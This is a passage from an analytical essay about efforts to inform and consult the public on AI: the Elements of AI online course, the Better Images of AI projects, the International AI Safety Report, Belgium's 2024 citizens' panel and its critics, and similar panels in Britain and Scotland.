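In 2018, the University of Helsinki and the Finnish company now called MinnaLearn released a free online course on the basics of AI. Aschemann reports in *Open Online Course Elements of AI* that more than 2 million people from over 170 countries have registered. About 40% are women, which is high for a course of this kind, and a quarter are over 45.

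Far fewer people finish the course. FCAI's *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*, published in 2021 by a Finnish research centre, put the completion rate at 15.9%. If that rate still holds, about 320,000 of the 2 million have completed the course. The same article quotes the university's rector as saying that about 2% of Finns had completed it, but the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans* says that just over 2% had attended. The difference matters because, at the overall completion rate, about six times as many Finns would have attended the course as completed it.

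Even 320,000 people is a large audience, but completion figures don't measure what people learned, and those who sign up are probably more curious about AI than most people. Nor is the aim entirely neutral. According to the Elements of AI website, the course's makers wanted people to feel "empowered, not threatened" by AI, though someone who understood AI very well might reasonably feel both. Finnish ministers have praised the course mainly for its contribution to skills and competitiveness.

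Better Images of AI (2023), a nonprofit collaboration, argues that photographs of humanlike robots create unrealistic expectations, spread fear and hide the people responsible for a system, so it offers editors a library of alternatives. AIxDESIGN (2024), which worked with the collaboration, describes a project that added 11 images by artists to the library with money from AI4Media, a European research network. A University of Cambridge diversity fund supported another project, *Better Images of AI Teaching and Learning*, which cites research on gender and racial stereotypes in pictures of AI and aimed to have artists show a wider range of people using and designing the technology.

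In these projects, scholars identified a problem and artists tried to fix it. This is a sensible division of labour, but it is less certain how much it helps readers. In the survey experiment with scary pictures of AI, images made a difference only in combination with the text beside them, so a better picture may do little for an article unless the text is already good.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is written mainly for policymakers. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for the series, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts from a range of disciplines contributed. The independent experts, not the governments, had the final say on its content. According to the Australian government's page on the report, the experts make no specific policy recommendations. Legislators who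 disagree about regulation can therefore use the same account of the evidence.

Most people, including most legislators, will encounter such a review only through a summary, and whoever writes the summary decides what they learn. A security association highlighted cheap tools for voice cloning, while a campaigner against superintelligence would probably highlight loss of control. Experts can also leave things out of their own summaries, as Dobbe complained about the first edition. To find out whether the review works, researchers would need to test what legislators and other readers remember from the summaries.

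### How Belgium's citizens' panel worked

A citizens' panel gives a small group of ordinary people several days to study a subject, question experts and agree on advice. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, held one in early 2024, while the country chaired the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws. The ministry said it chose AI because the technology was promising but very topical. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), by the Belgian Presidency of the Council, explains how the panel worked.

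The organisers drew 16,200 names at random from a database of three million residents and sent each person a letter. They sent half the letters to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who are less likely to accept. About 7% of those invited, or 1,170 people, signed up. The organisers then chose 60 of them to roughly match the population in age, region, language and schooling, with extra places for young people about to vote in their first European election.

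The organisers drew lots to decide whom to invite, but those invited could decline. The organisers could correct for age or region, but not for curiosity about AI or trust in government, and they did not fully correct for schooling. About 13 of the 60 members should have had no more than a lower secondary education, but only ten did. To make attendance easier, the ministry paid each member €320 for the whole panel and provided meals, childcare, interpreters and hotel rooms for those who lived far away. Only three people dropped out.

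The panel met for three weekends. On the first, members tried out or watched 15 uses of AI, in fields from health to defence, and wrote questions that experts answered the next day. On the second, they heard about the EU's new AI law and split into groups to discuss work, education, democracy and other subjects they had chosen. On the third, experts commented on the members' drafts, and the members revised the drafts and voted on each message.

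The members approved nine messages almost unanimously. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, schools to teach children how to use it critically, and the EU to lead on global agreements. They called monopolies in AI unsustainable because they give a few companies too much power, and suggested a tax on robots to help pay for retraining. One member abstained on the message about keeping humans involved in decisions. He agreed with it but felt he had hardly been able to join the debate.

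The organisers left out how AI works because they thought the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". After three weekends of two-way discussion, the members' first request to governments was for more one-way explanation, in the form of a large campaign to inform the public about AI. They wanted some of it to take place in community centres, youth organisations and retirement homes, where people feel at home.

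### Why the members became less worried

The members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and end of the panel. These are some of their average answers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
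| People chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The organisers present these results as proof that citizens' panels change people, though they accept that the results apply only to the members. But this was only a before-and-after study, and most of its questions about AI came from a published psychological scale and measured attitudes rather than understanding. The members also almost stopped calling AI a threat to employment, which is especially puzzling because they warn of rising unemployment in their own report and quote a forecast that 7% of jobs will disappear.

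The choice of experts may explain part of the change. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed all three weekends and interviewed the organisers. They report that most experts at the first weekend were positive about AI, but that the organisers still found the members too critical and changed the line-up for the last weekend to "re-balance" their view. At the Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the audience heard a warning and became more worried. In both cases, people moved towards the views of the speakers the organisers had chosen. A panel on existential risk could therefore alarm or reassure its members, depending on which experts the organisers invited.

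### What officials did with the results

The members presented their report on 25 May 2024. According to the Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, the prime minister told them, "Now it is up to us to continue the work." A vice-president of the European Commission said their vision could inspire "all levels of governance". Neither statement commits anyone to a particular proposal.

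The timing made it hard for the panel to do more, because EU negotiators had agreed on the AI law in December 2023, 11 weeks before the panel first met. The organisers hoped instead to inspire the EU's strategic plan for the next five years, which leaders adopted a month after the presentation. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel, describes the messages as a general direction rather than specific measures. The organisers chose this approach to keep the advice from quickly becoming obsolete. But it also makes the advice easy to praise and ignore, because nobody can check whether a government has followed a general direction.

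Petit and Oleart call the exercise "citizenwashing", meaning that officials appear to consult the public without seriously considering its answers. They object that the panel could discuss how AI should develop but not whether it should. None of the more than 40 experts who took part came from trade unions or digital rights groups. A suggested reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. When one member pointed out that Ukraine kept coming up in the talks on defence but Israel's use of AI in Gaza did not, a moderator interrupted and moved on. The official report's acknowledgements also list a Microsoft employee among the seven members of the committee that oversaw the panel.

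These are serious faults, but the members were less compliant than the charge of citizenwashing suggests, and the charge better fits what officials did with their messages. The members attacked monopolies, proposed a robot tax and devoted a whole message to the environment, although Petit and Oleart say that the final visions mostly supported existing EU policy and contained little about wider harms. Press Club Brussels also reports that the members cared about AI's environmental effects and deepfakes, which received less attention in EU policy.

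Petit and Oleart found similar problems in a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds, which brought together 150 people from across the EU. One expert session included a promotional video from the carmaker Renault but no critical view. An improvised comedy troupe answered members' questions alongside the experts. On the last weekend, someone still had to ask what the metaverse was. The members nevertheless produced 23 recommendations, which the Commission mostly kept separate from its own plan and used where they supported its arguments.

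### Small panels and the people outside them

Sixty people are too few to measure public opinion. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and this one was not perfectly random. But a panel is meant to show what people might think about an unfamiliar subject after they have had time to study it and hear from others, an opportunity most poll respondents have not had.

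The political theorist Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart cite, makes the stronger objection that everyone outside the panel would have to defer blindly to its members. This matters less when a panel only gives advice and the public can follow its discussions. In Belgium, the organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came, so most Belgians had no chance to learn from the panel or argue with it. A panel that reporters do not cover mainly informs its own members, and it costs much more per person than an online course.

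Britain's People's Panel on AI met around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Two weeks later, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) welcomed a mention of the panel in an account of a climate change event, and asked readers to report any other uses of its recommendations. The organisers were already having to search for evidence of the panel's influence, though it was too early to judge how much it had.

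The same organisation later convened a panel to advise researchers instead of governments. The panel spent about a year on AI as part of Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, a British programme. Social scientists reviewed the evidence on public attitudes to AI, and one of them presented the results in Parliament. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* says the review "benefited enormously" from the panel's input, and the panel's convenor also reports tangible improvements. Both had reason to speak well of the project, but it could plausibly have worked better than advising governments, because a research team can change its report the week after a meeting, while a ministry has to persuade other ministries, a parliament and perhaps 26 other countries.

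Online discussions can include many more people. The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, which asks people in many countries about AI and has them vote on one another's answers. It covers far more of the world than a panel in Brussels can. But participants do not spend three weekends questioning experts, so their answers are more like good poll responses than a panel's considered advice.

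The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 report to the Scottish government that recommends a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. The report cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions on AI. A permanent assembly could give advice while a law was still in draft, which the Belgian panel could not. It could also ask ministers what they had done about its earlier recommendations. Ministers could still ignore it unless they had to say publicly whether they accepted each recommendation and why.
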